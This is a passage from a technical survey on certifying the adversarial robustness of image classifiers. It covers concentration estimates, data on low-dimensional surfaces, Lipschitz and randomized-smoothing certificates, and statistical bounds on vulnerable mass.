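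In another of their examples, the isoperimetric lower bound is vacuous even though the data lies on the sphere itself. The angle between a class 1 input and a fixed point P is uniformly distributed from 0 to 0.1 radians. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere. A plane that cuts off the cap containing class 1 classifies every input correctly. If the attacker may move an input by 0.01 along the sphere, a tenth of class 1 is vulnerable but almost none of class 2, so the robust error is about 5% when the classes are equally common. The bound is vacuous because the density of class 1 is unbounded at P.

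These results show that robust classifiers exist, but the construction requires the sets S_k as input. So the results do not conflict with theorems on how hard such classifiers can be to find.

### Estimating concentration from samples

The strength of a lower bound on robust error for real images depends on how little a set can grow when thickened. The r-thickening of a set contains every point within distance r of it. Let h(α, r) be the smallest probability that the r-thickening of a set can have if the set has probability at least α. If an error means a prediction that differs from the correct label of the perturbed input, a classifier with ordinary error α has robust error at least h(α, r). When h(α, r) is close to α, concentration implies little robust error beyond α.

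Computing h exactly would require knowing the density of the data and searching all possible sets. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use samples instead of the density and search a restricted family of sets. If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to r, the family consists of the complements of unions of T boxes. If the attacker may make changes of Euclidean length up to r, it consists of unions of T balls. They prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the smallest growth in the sample converges to h(α, r) with probability 1 as T grows, provided the sample has at least T⁴ points.

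The theorem assumes an exact search, which takes too much computation, so the paper uses a heuristic to choose the boxes. The heuristic ranks training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, groups the most tightly packed images into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes counts as an error. The error region therefore lies where data is sparse, so expanding this region adds few images to it.

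Each set found this way is an error set with little growth, so the probability of the thickened set is an upper estimate of h. A better search can only lower this estimate. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, obtained a much lower estimate by searching half-spaces. The next table compares the two methods on test images. The radius is the largest change allowed to any coordinate, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

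| Dataset | Error set, at least | Radius | Thickened set, 2019 | Thickened set, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Half-spaces are convenient because a thickened half-space is another half-space. If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to r, the distance from a point x outside the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0 to that half-space is (w·x + b)/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. The data should vary a lot along a good direction w compared with ‖w‖₁. Prescott and colleagues try the principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variance, and versions of them with each coordinate raised to a power. For each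 candidate, they choose b so that the half-space contains a fraction α of the training images.

In some directions, such as average brightness, a small perturbation reaches few additional images. An attacker who changes every pixel by at most 8/255 changes the average by at most 0.031, however many pixels the image has. If average brightness were normally distributed with standard deviation 0.12, the brightest 5% of images and those the attacker could make as bright would together be only 8.3% of all images.

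Prescott and colleagues checked their method on standard normal data in 784 dimensions, where the answer is known. For α = 0.5 and r = 1, the true value is 84.13% and their estimate was 84.18%. The box method found only sets whose thickening covered all the data. On images, half-spaces need not be the sets that grow least, so they give only an upper bound on h. Since h can never be below α, h for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lies between 5% and roughly 6.3%, apart from sampling error.

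Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their estimates with the best trained networks of the time, matching α to each network's ordinary error:

- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained network from 2018 had robust error 53%, against an estimate of 29%.
- On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 10.7% and 8.3%, which suggested that the network was close to the limit.
- On MNIST with Euclidean changes of up to 1.5, they were 20% and 2.1%.

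Although the half-space result of 1.8% for MNIST at 0.3 uses a slightly smaller α, it makes it likely that the apparent closeness came from the weaker search. The network figures are now old, but the estimated limits depend only on the data, and they make concentration an unlikely explanation for vulnerability on these datasets.

The estimates do not show that anyone can train a classifier with such errors. The classifier in question is correct everywhere outside the error set, and a learner may be unable to find it. The estimates also do not measure how much data must lie near the boundary between classes, because they concern error sets of 1% or 5% and do not count a perturbation that changes the correct label as an attack. If two true classes touched, even a perfect classifier would have vulnerable mass near the border, and h would not measure it. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the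 distances between differently labelled images give more direct evidence on that question.

### Does higher resolution make images more vulnerable?

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, varied the number of pixels while keeping the subject matter fixed. It used three datasets: VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 kinds of dish) and ResynthDB (AI-generated images, classified by the generator that made them). Each image was scaled down from a larger original to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For every dataset and resolution, the study trained four network architectures in four ways: normally, adversarially, on JPEG-compressed images and on denoised images. This made 192 networks.

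The paper measured localization by drawing a box around each class's images, aligned with their principal components, and computing λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the box's number of dimensions. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ). For an average VegSeed class, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, so the mean side length of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05 of the pixel range. The other datasets showed the same pattern.

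Part of this rise is an artefact of the small sample. A colour image at 96 pixels has 27,648 coordinates, but each VegSeed class supplied only about 30,000 images, nearly all of them altered copies of 300 originals. With so few images per coordinate, a box fits too tightly in some directions. This would raise λ by about 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels even for normal noise. The measured rises were much larger, at 1.4 to 2.1, so most of the rise is probably real.

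But λ for the whole VegSeed dataset also rose, from 0.43 to 2.31, so most of the shrinkage is common to all classes and is weak evidence of whether they are separated. The shrinkage does make the cube theorem ineffective. With these values of λ, it guarantees nothing for an average VegSeed class until the root-mean-square change per pixel reaches 0.50 of the full range at 32 pixels and 0.96 at 96.

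The study then attacked every network and recorded the mean squared change per pixel at which the network misclassified 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this number fell sharply as resolution rose, and the study concludes that adversarial examples become easier to make. This conclusion depends on measuring the change per pixel. A mean squared change of s over n coordinates has Euclidean length √(ns), and an image with 400 pixels per side has 39 times as many coordinates as one with 64. The last two columns convert the results.

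| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Euclidean length, 64 pixels | Euclidean length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At a fixed Euclidean radius, the best high-resolution networks were therefore harder to fool than the best low-resolution ones. But on ResynthDB, fooling an undefended ResNet-50 (a standard image network) took a change of length 0.29 at 64 pixels and only 0.16 at 400.

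Mean squared change is still a sensible scale for what a person can see, and on that scale the networks did become less robust at higher resolution. But more pixels need not reduce robustness. A classifier for images of 256 pixels per side could average each 4-by-4 block and pass the result to a network for 64 pixels. Averaging cannot increase the mean square of a perturbation, so fooling this classifier takes at least the mean squared change that fools the small network. By the study's measurements, that is 4 to 11 times what fooled the best networks trained directly at 256 pixels. (The study shrank its images by interpolation, so the small network would need retraining on block averages.) The classifier would probably be less accurate, however, because the low-resolution networks usually made more errors on unperturbed images. Networks probably gain accuracy from fine detail that an attacker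 can alter with a small mean squared change. The study leaves open whether geometry, the data or the architecture is responsible for the loss of robustness.

It also tested attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. Averaged over target classes, these needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an unrestricted attack, or 1.5 to 2 times the distance. For data on the cube, a theorem limits the extra distance needed to reach a chosen class region to about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), provided every class region fills at least a fraction V₀ of the volume. This limit is 0.86 for V₀ = 0.1 in any dimension. The theorem also assumes bounded densities, so it does not explain the measurements.

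### Data on a lower-dimensional surface

In an extreme case of localization, the data lies on a curve or surface of dimension m < n, which has zero volume in the n-dimensional input space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as such a surface and stresses the codimension, n − m. A classifier can be right at every point of the surface and wrong just off it. To be robust at radius r, it must be right throughout the n-dimensional tube of radius r around the surface.

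A linear classifier shows how the codimension can matter. Suppose the data lies in an m-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input space, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Only the part of w inside the subspace affects its predictions on the data. The perpendicular part tilts the boundary, which multiplies its distance from every input by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the boundary and the subspace. Every gradient descent update is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the perpendicular part from its random starting value. If all the weights have similar sizes, sin θ is about √(m/n). For m = 10 and n = 784, the perpendicular part brings the boundary about nine times closer to the data without changing accuracy.

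When data lie on a surface, the vulnerable mass need not follow the first-order law that holds for data with a density. How it grows with r depends on how the boundary meets the surface.

If the boundary runs **parallel** to the surface at distance t, the vulnerable mass is 0 for r < t and 1 for r > t. For the two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3, a boundary at radius 1.15 gives t = 0.15. A test at r = 0.14 would find no vulnerable inputs, even though every input is vulnerable at r = 0.16. If the data has some thickness, the vulnerable mass rises steeply instead of jumping. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.01 perpendicular to the surface, it rises from 2% at r = 0.13 to 98% at r = 0.17.

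If the surface containing the data crosses the decision boundary at an angle θ, the vulnerable mass grows in proportion to r/sin θ for small r. For example, if the data is uniform on a segment of length 2 that crosses a flat boundary at the segment's midpoint, the vulnerable mass is r/sin θ until it reaches 1. At r = 0.01, it is 1% for a right angle but 57% for an angle of one degree.

Data can touch the boundary without crossing it, as when the data lie at (x, x²), with x uniform on [−1, 1], and the boundary is the line y = 0. Each point is at distance x² from the boundary, so it is vulnerable when |x| is less than √r. The vulnerable mass is therefore √r, or 10% at r = 0.01. If the data lie on the flatter curve (x, x⁴), the vulnerable mass is the fourth root of r, or 32% at the same r. In both cases the classifier gives every data point the same class, except perhaps the one at x = 0, and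 the boundary has measure zero.

All these attacks move inputs off the surface that contains the data. An attacker who had to keep them on the parabola, or on one of the spheres, could achieve almost nothing.

The best boundary between surfaces also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the *decision axis* as the set of points whose nearest data points include points of at least two classes. No boundary stays farther from the data than this set. For two concentric spheres and Euclidean distance, the decision axis is the sphere halfway between them. If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to r, the balls around points are cubes, and a cube resting on the inner sphere touches the outer sphere with its corners. In 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, the decision axis for this attacker comes within a Euclidean distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, while the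 Euclidean decision axis stays 0.15 away. So a classifier with the best possible boundary against coordinate-wise changes can be easy to fool with a Euclidean change of 0.04.

### Growth exponents

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, October 2026) covers crossing and touching boundaries with one formula. It assumes that the data has a density on a compact m-dimensional surface. Let φ(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that brings x to the boundary. The vulnerable mass at radius r is then essentially the probability that φ(x) ≤ r, and the quantity of interest is the mass that becomes vulnerable when the radius rises from r to r + t.

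Suppose that the points with φ = r include a piece of dimension j, and that moving a small distance s away from this piece, within the data surface, raises φ by about s^β. The points that become vulnerable are then those with s up to about t^(1/β). They fill a neighbourhood of the piece whose cross-section has dimension m − j, so their probability is between two constant multiples of

t^((m − j)/β).

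An ordinary crossing has j = m − 1 and β = 1, so growth is linear. The parabola has m = 1, j = 0 and β = 2 at r = 0, so growth is proportional to √t. A bowl-shaped surface of dimension m that touches the boundary at one point has exponent m/2. With m = 10 and x uniform in the unit ball, the vulnerable mass at r = 0.01 is 10^(−10), because points near the contact make up a tiny share of a ten-dimensional surface. If a two-dimensional surface touches the boundary along a line, as y = x₁² does, the exponent is again 1/2.

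This result follows mostly from its assumptions. Huang assumes that φ lies between two fixed multiples of s^β, where s is the distance, and that the density lies between two positive constants in suitable coordinates. The rest of the argument is the volume of a small ball in m − j dimensions. The framework excludes plateaus where φ is constant on a piece of full dimension m, so it does not cover the jump at a parallel boundary.

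Huang states the law for almost every radius r > 0, which leaves out the most striking cases, those with an exponent below 1. Vulnerable mass never decreases as r grows, so by a theorem of Lebesgue it has a finite derivative at almost every r. An exponent below 1 means an infinite derivative, so it can occur only at exceptional radii. One example is the parabola's contact at r = 0. Another occurs if the parabola is raised to (x, 0.15 + x²). The vulnerable mass is then 0 up to r = 0.15 and √(r − 0.15) just after it, reaching 10% at r = 0.16. The volume calculation still works at such a radius if the power law for φ holds there, but Huang's result does not guarantee that it does.

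Huang describes the theory's scope as "structural rather than algorithmic", and the theory includes no method for finding m, j, β or the constants for a trained network. An exponent without its constants cannot bound the vulnerable mass at any given radius. The segment that crosses the boundary, for example, has an exponent of 1 at every angle, but its vulnerable mass at r = 0.01 rises from 1% to 57% as the angle falls from 90 degrees to 1 degree.

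## Computing a certificate for a given model

We have no formula for a trained network's decision boundary and don't know the data measure μ, but we can still bound the vulnerable mass μ(V_r). A pointwise certificate proves that one input is not vulnerable at radius r, and trying to certify each input in a random sample gives this bound. Any method works as long as it never certifies a vulnerable input. The verifier of Lange and Vasilyan is one such method, but it applies only to their family of classifiers. The methods below apply to neural networks.

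### A margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

Suppose a network computes a list of scores F(x), one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. F is L-Lipschitz if ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′, so L limits how fast the scores can change. The margin at x is the gap between the two highest scores. For Euclidean length, the certificate in the tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), *Lipschitz Thinking*, is

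certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

To see why, let y be the predicted class and j any other class. The difference F_y − F_j changes by at most √2 times the length of the change in F, which is at most √2 · L · ‖x − x′‖. Class j cannot score higher than y until this bound reaches the margin. If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Computing the radius takes one run of the network.

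A good value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid one, but the product can be far too large. The constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they have constant 1, but the product is 100, and for ten such pairs it is 10^20. Even the smallest valid L can give a loose certificate, because it depends on the steepest place in the input space, which may be far from x.

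Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. Some methods add a training penalty that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. Brau and colleagues point out that this makes the matrices nearly orthogonal but does not guarantee the constant. Other methods compute each matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1, or keep the matrix exactly orthogonal throughout training.

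Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

With two classes, a single 1-Lipschitz score F that is zero on the decision boundary D satisfies |F(x)| ≤ dist(x, D). The certificate is exact if |F(x)| equals that distance, and some researchers train networks to make the two equal.

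### Exact and relaxed verification

A verifier takes an input x and a radius r and looks for an x′ within r of x that the model assigns to a different class. For a ReLU network, it can express the search as linear constraints plus one yes-or-no variable per unit, which records whether the unit outputs 0. A complete verifier either finds such an x′ or proves that none exists, so it decides exactly whether x is in V_r. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time. If 100 units can switch between zero and positive output within the ball around x, there are up to 2^100 cases.

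Incomplete verifiers solve an easier problem and sometimes return "unknown". Interval propagation, for example, keeps only a range of possible values for each unit. Suppose x lies in [0, 2], two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 1, but interval propagation combines the two hidden ranges [0, 2] into an output range of [−1, 3], so it cannot rule out a change of sign. A linear relaxation tracks how each unit depends on x, and here it gives exactly 1.

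*Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) states that both approaches take too much time and memory for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) cautions that poor results on large problems may come from loose relaxations, but may also come from networks that were not robust in the first place.

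### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs nothing except the ability to run a classifier f. Choose a noise level σ, and let g(x) be the class that f most often assigns to x + σz, where z is standard normal. If f assigns class A to these noisy copies with probability p > 1/2, then g predicts A at every point closer to x than

σΦ^(−1)(p)

in Euclidean distance. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

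*Proof.* Suppose the attacker moves x by δ. Among all classifiers that assign A to noisy copies of x with probability p, we look for the one that assigns A least often to noisy copies of x + δ. Lee and colleagues find it greedily. Give class A to the points whose density around x is highest relative to their density around x + δ, and stop when the probability around x reaches p. For normal noise, this ratio depends only on the coordinate in the direction of δ, so the worst case is a half-space perpendicular to δ. Its probability around x + δ is Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ^(−1)(p). ∎

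With more than two classes, if the runner-up has probability q < 1 − p, the radius increases to (σ/2)(Φ^(−1)(p) − Φ^(−1)(q)). For σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this is 0.38 instead of 0.13. Practitioners usually use the simpler formula because it requires estimating only one probability.

The certificate covers g, not f, so the user has to deploy g, which means running f on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but the extra noise hides more of the image and makes g less accurate.

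The exact value of p is unknown, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on p, computed from N noisy copies. If all N copies get class A and the permitted failure probability is α, the limit is α^(1/N). With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the largest certifiable radius is 1.23 from 1,000 copies and 1.91 from 100,000, however robust g is.

The radius is also loose whenever the true boundary is very different from that of the worst-case half-space. Suppose f predicts A exactly inside a ball around x that contains 99% of the noisy copies. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.5, g keeps its prediction up to a distance of about 6.8, but the certified radius is only 1.16. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves a similar result for cone-shaped boundaries and uniform noise, where the gap grows with the sharpness of the cone and with the dimension. The paper also tests for looseness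 by using the fact that, with uniform noise, the certificate can be optimal only if the probability of the predicted class falls as the noise widens. For three CIFAR-10 models, that probability rose on about 41% of the images.

Extra information can recover some of the lost radius. The same paper shows that probing f with several noise distributions can approach the best possible certificate, but in general the number of distributions needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Cullen and colleagues use neighbouring inputs instead. If a point at distance 0.2 from x has a certified radius of 0.8, the triangle inequality gives x a radius of 0.6. Searching for such neighbours enlarged the radius by 5% on average for more than 80% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a set of downsized photographs.

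The guarantee can be much weaker for other norms. A Euclidean radius of 1.16 in 3,072 dimensions covers an attacker who changes every coordinate by at most 0.021, or about five of the 255 brightness steps. In 150,528 dimensions, the same radius covers changes of less than one step per coordinate. Lee and colleagues handle discrete inputs with noise that leaves each coordinate unchanged with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it at random. Their certificate covers any attacker who changes no more than a certain number of coordinates.

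### From tested inputs to the population

Let c(r) be the probability that a method certifies a random input from μ at radius r. Since the method never certifies a vulnerable input, μ(V_r) ≤ 1 − c(r). We can estimate c(r) by drawing n inputs independently from μ, none of them used to train or choose the model, and counting how many the method certifies. Labels are unnecessary, because a wrong prediction can also be stable.

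By Hoeffding's inequality, the certified fraction of the n sampled inputs differs from c(r) by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, t is 1.4 percentage points. If the method certifies 7,000 of the inputs, c(r) is within 1.4 points of 70%, so the vulnerable mass is at most 31.4%. An exact one-sided binomial bound lowers this to about 30.8%. If the method certifies all 10,000 inputs, the binomial bound on the vulnerable mass is 0.03%.

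The calculation does not depend on the dimension, the size of the network or the shape of the boundary. It requires that future inputs come from the same μ, that the computer's arithmetic matches the mathematics, and that the sample is large enough. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class. Even a simple random sample of that size would leave a margin of 8.6 percentage points.

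Reusing a test set weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests 100 models on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once, which raises the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

One can record the largest certified radius R_i for each of n test inputs instead of fixing r. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nt²), the fraction of inputs with R_i ≥ r is within t of its true probability for every r simultaneously. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single fixed r, so 10,000 inputs are enough to estimate the whole curve to within 1.4 percentage points, with the same confidence as at one radius.

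The error of 1.4 points does not shrink with r, so this curve cannot show that vulnerable mass tends to zero, which the theorem on null boundaries does show. But the curve gives numbers at the radii that matter in practice.

**Smoothing's own failures.** A smoothing certificate is wrong with probability at most α, because the noisy copies may be unrepresentative. If each test input gets its own independent noise, a vulnerable input receives a certificate with probability at most α. Hence

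μ(V_r) ≤ 1 − c(r) + α,

where V_r is now the vulnerable set of g. With α = 0.001, the bound in the example rises from 31.4% to 31.5%.

It is harder to guarantee that every certificate is right. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.001, about ten could be wrong. Lowering α to 0.000001 makes all 10,000 certificates valid with probability at least 99%, and reduces the largest radius available from 100,000 noisy copies only from 1.91 to 1.82.

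### Attacks give the other side of the bracket

If an attack changes the prediction at x within radius r, then x is in V_r. The attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the vulnerable mass, and the fraction of inputs not certified is an upper bound, up to sampling error. Suppose that, out of 10,000 inputs, a method certifies 7,000 and an attack succeeds on 2,100. Allowing 1.4 points of sampling error on each side, the vulnerable mass is between 19.6% and 31.4% with 95% confidence. The remaining 900 inputs are undecided, and resolving them requires a stronger attack, a tighter certificate or a complete verifier rather than more data.

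Burfitt and colleagues use attacks in this way to measure boundary volume. They draw 100,000 random points from a region and run the fast gradient sign method on each. This attack takes one step, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The fraction of points whose prediction changes is an estimate of a lower bound on the share of the region inside the tube. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sampling error reaches one percentage point is at most about 4 in a billion.

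Burfitt and colleagues mainly report results for two regions. One consists of cubes that extend 0.2 in each coordinate, for most networks, around the training images. The other consists of similar cubes around points on the boundary, which they find by repeatedly halving the segment between two training images of different classes. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training) from 0 to 0.5, and trained ten networks for each setting.

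For convolutional networks, the tube volume around the training images reached a minimum at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume around the boundary points generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, accuracy was best where the volume around the boundary points reached a maximum. The results support a link between a small boundary and high accuracy only for convolutional networks near the training data.

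These volumes are not lower bounds on vulnerable mass, because the random points do not come from μ. In 784 dimensions, a random point in such a cube lies a Euclidean distance of about 3.2 from its training image, so it looks like a noisy digit. Running the same attack on fresh test images would give a valid bound, though perhaps a weak one. Burfitt and colleagues report that the attack often fails away from the data, because the gradients there are close to zero.

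### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Most papers report certified accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. Subtracting it from 1 gives an upper bound on the robust error, and therefore on the vulnerable mass.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results for Lipschitz networks. It updates orthogonal matrices directly with a fast approximation and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, based on a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. Its largest network has two billion parameters. The next table gives its best results for Euclidean perturbations.

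| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Vulnerable mass, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 77.6% |

The last column ignores sampling error and counts every misclassified input as vulnerable. On ImageNet at radius 1, 41.0% of inputs are correctly classified and 22.4% are both correctly classified and certified, so at most 18.6% are correctly classified but vulnerable. Counting the inputs that are certified but misclassified would tighten the bound on vulnerable mass, but papers rarely report that number.

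The CIFAR-10 network also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model. BRONet, a 2025 network trained with the same kind of extra data, reached 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the three CIFAR-10 radii. The improvements at the two larger radii are within the 1.4-point margin for 10,000 test images, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

The radii are small. A Euclidean change of 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by less than one brightness step, though an attacker could instead use all of it to alter a single value by 36 steps.

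*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports record certified accuracies for smoothing under Euclidean perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A diffusion model removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. Small errors in the diffusion model's noise estimate alter the image, so the classifier is trained to withstand those alterations. The 22.4% on ImageNet is therefore a record for Lipschitz networks, and smoothing may certify more images at that radius, though its guarantee holds only with high probability.

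### A proposed cap from label uncertainty

Some images have no certain label. A blurred animal seen from behind could be a cat or a dog, and no classifier can be right in both cases. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, measures this uncertainty. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that it also limits certified accuracy.

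Part of the argument is sound. If a classifier is correct and robust at an input, it is correct after a random perturbation of size at most r. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs. Zhang and Sun prove that random perturbation never lowers the Bayes error, so this limit is at most 1 minus the original Bayes error. They estimate that error to be at most 5.2% for CIFAR-10, so label uncertainty alone still allows an accuracy of about 95%.

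Their much lower cap of 67.49% on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 2/255 in each coordinate, depends on a further step. They find where the most likely label of a randomly perturbed input changes, and count every input within r of those places as lost. This assumes that the classifier's boundary is there, but a classifier can have its boundary elsewhere or have none. Suppose the data is uniform on [0, 1], the label is 1 between 0.44 and 0.56 and 0 elsewhere, and r = 0.1. After random perturbation, label 1 is still more likely between 0.44 and 0.56, so the method counts everything from 0.34 to 0.66 as lost and gives a cap of 68%. The constant classifier 0 exceeds this cap, since it is robust everywhere and correct on 88% of inputs.

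The 67.49% figure is therefore an estimate for one way of placing the boundary, not a limit for all classifiers. It also depends on estimating the density of each class in 3,072 dimensions from a limited number of images. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels and found that the smallest is 27 times the radius of 2/255. Zhang and Sun reply that separation in a dataset does not remove uncertainty about labels, and note that human annotators disagreed on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in one relabelling study.

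Zhang and Sun cite 62.84%, from 2023, as the best certified accuracy at this radius. Hu and colleagues report 81.7% and 68.6%, which are above the estimated cap of 67.49% but don't contradict it, because they are for Euclidean balls too small to cover all changes of up to 2/255 per coordinate. Covering those changes requires a Euclidean radius of 111/255, and certified accuracy is already down to 55.8% at 108/255. A future result above 67.49% at 2/255 would contradict the estimate but would not violate any theorem.

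### Attackers with an average budget

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) considers an attacker who may move some inputs far and others not at all, as long as the average distance over the sample is at most ε. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, its average can rise by at most Lε. Chu's certificate also works for losses that are not Lipschitz.

Let Δ(t) be the largest increase in loss that a move of length at most t can cause at any sample input, and let C be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below Δ. The average loss can then rise by at most C(ε).

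*Proof.* Moving an input by a distance t raises its loss by at most Δ(t) ≤ C(t). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average, so the average rise is at most C(ε). ∎

For an L-Lipschitz loss, Δ(t) ≤ Lt, so C(ε) ≤ Lε and the new bound is never worse than the Lipschitz bound. It can be better when the loss levels off, because C levels off too.

A loss that counts errors jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no Lipschitz constant. For this loss, C(t) is at most t/ρ if every correctly classified sample input is at least ρ from the nearest wrong prediction. With ρ = 0.1 and an average budget of t = 0.001, the attacker can raise the error by at most one percentage point. However, finding ρ requires a pointwise certificate for every correctly classified input, and at the same budget, a single such input only 0.0005 from a wrong prediction makes the bound useless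 by pushing it above 100%.

When the limit r applies to each input separately instead, Chu shows that the worst-case loss is the robust error of the sample. This error is at most δ exactly when, for at least a share 1 − δ of the sample, the classifier assigns the correct class throughout the ball of radius r around the input. This condition nearly restates the definition, but it gives the sample version of a compact core.

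These results apply only to the sample. To extend them to the population for all classifiers at once, Chu makes the budget large enough to cover the distance between the sample and the true distribution. That distance shrinks only like N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions. For 10,000 examples and d = 784, N^(−1/d) is 0.99, so even that many examples hardly reduce the distance. The binomial bound avoids this problem because it concerns a single classifier, fixed before the test inputs are drawn.

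## What a certificate leaves unprotected

Suppose we have shown that a classifier's vulnerable mass at radius r is at most 0.1%. This limits the risk for one input drawn at random from μ when the attacker can change it by at most r in one particular norm, but real attackers can also make changes outside that limit.

### Attackers choose their inputs

With a vulnerable mass of 0.1%, the probability that at least one of 5,000 random inputs is vulnerable is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. An attacker who collects 5,000 photographs will therefore almost certainly have at least one that can be altered to change the classifier's output. To keep this probability below 1%, the vulnerable mass would have to be no more than about 0.0002%. Proving a mass that small with the binomial bound takes about 1.5 million random inputs, all of them certified.

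The remedy is to compute a pointwise certificate for every input the deployed system receives. Suppose an attacker replaces a genuine input x with x′, where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. If the method certifies x′ at radius r, the prediction is constant on the ball of radius r around x′. That ball contains x, so f(x′) = f(x) and the attack has failed. Every successful attack therefore produces an input that fails certification, and a person can review those inputs.

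If a system accepts only certified inputs and the method certifies 70% of ordinary ones, people have to review the other 30%. With randomized smoothing, each check takes many runs of the model and can wrongly certify a vulnerable input with a small probability, up to α. An attacker who submits 5,000 vulnerable inputs at α = 0.001 can expect up to five false certificates, so α has to be much smaller in a deployed system than in a one-off test.

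### Averages hide groups

If a group has probability q, the vulnerable share of that group can be as high as μ(V_r)/q. If the overall vulnerable mass is bounded by 1%, up to 5% of a group that makes up a fifth of the data can be vulnerable, and a group that makes up 1% or less, such as a rare class, can be entirely vulnerable.

We can instead bound each class separately, but then only the test inputs from that class count. If 10,000 random inputs include 100 from a rare class and the method certifies all 100, the vulnerable mass within the class is at most 3.0% with 95% confidence. For the bounds on ten such classes to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be loosened to 5.2%. If we sample 299 inputs directly from a single rare class and the method certifies all of them, the bound for that class falls to 1%. Separate bounds only help groups that are named in advance.

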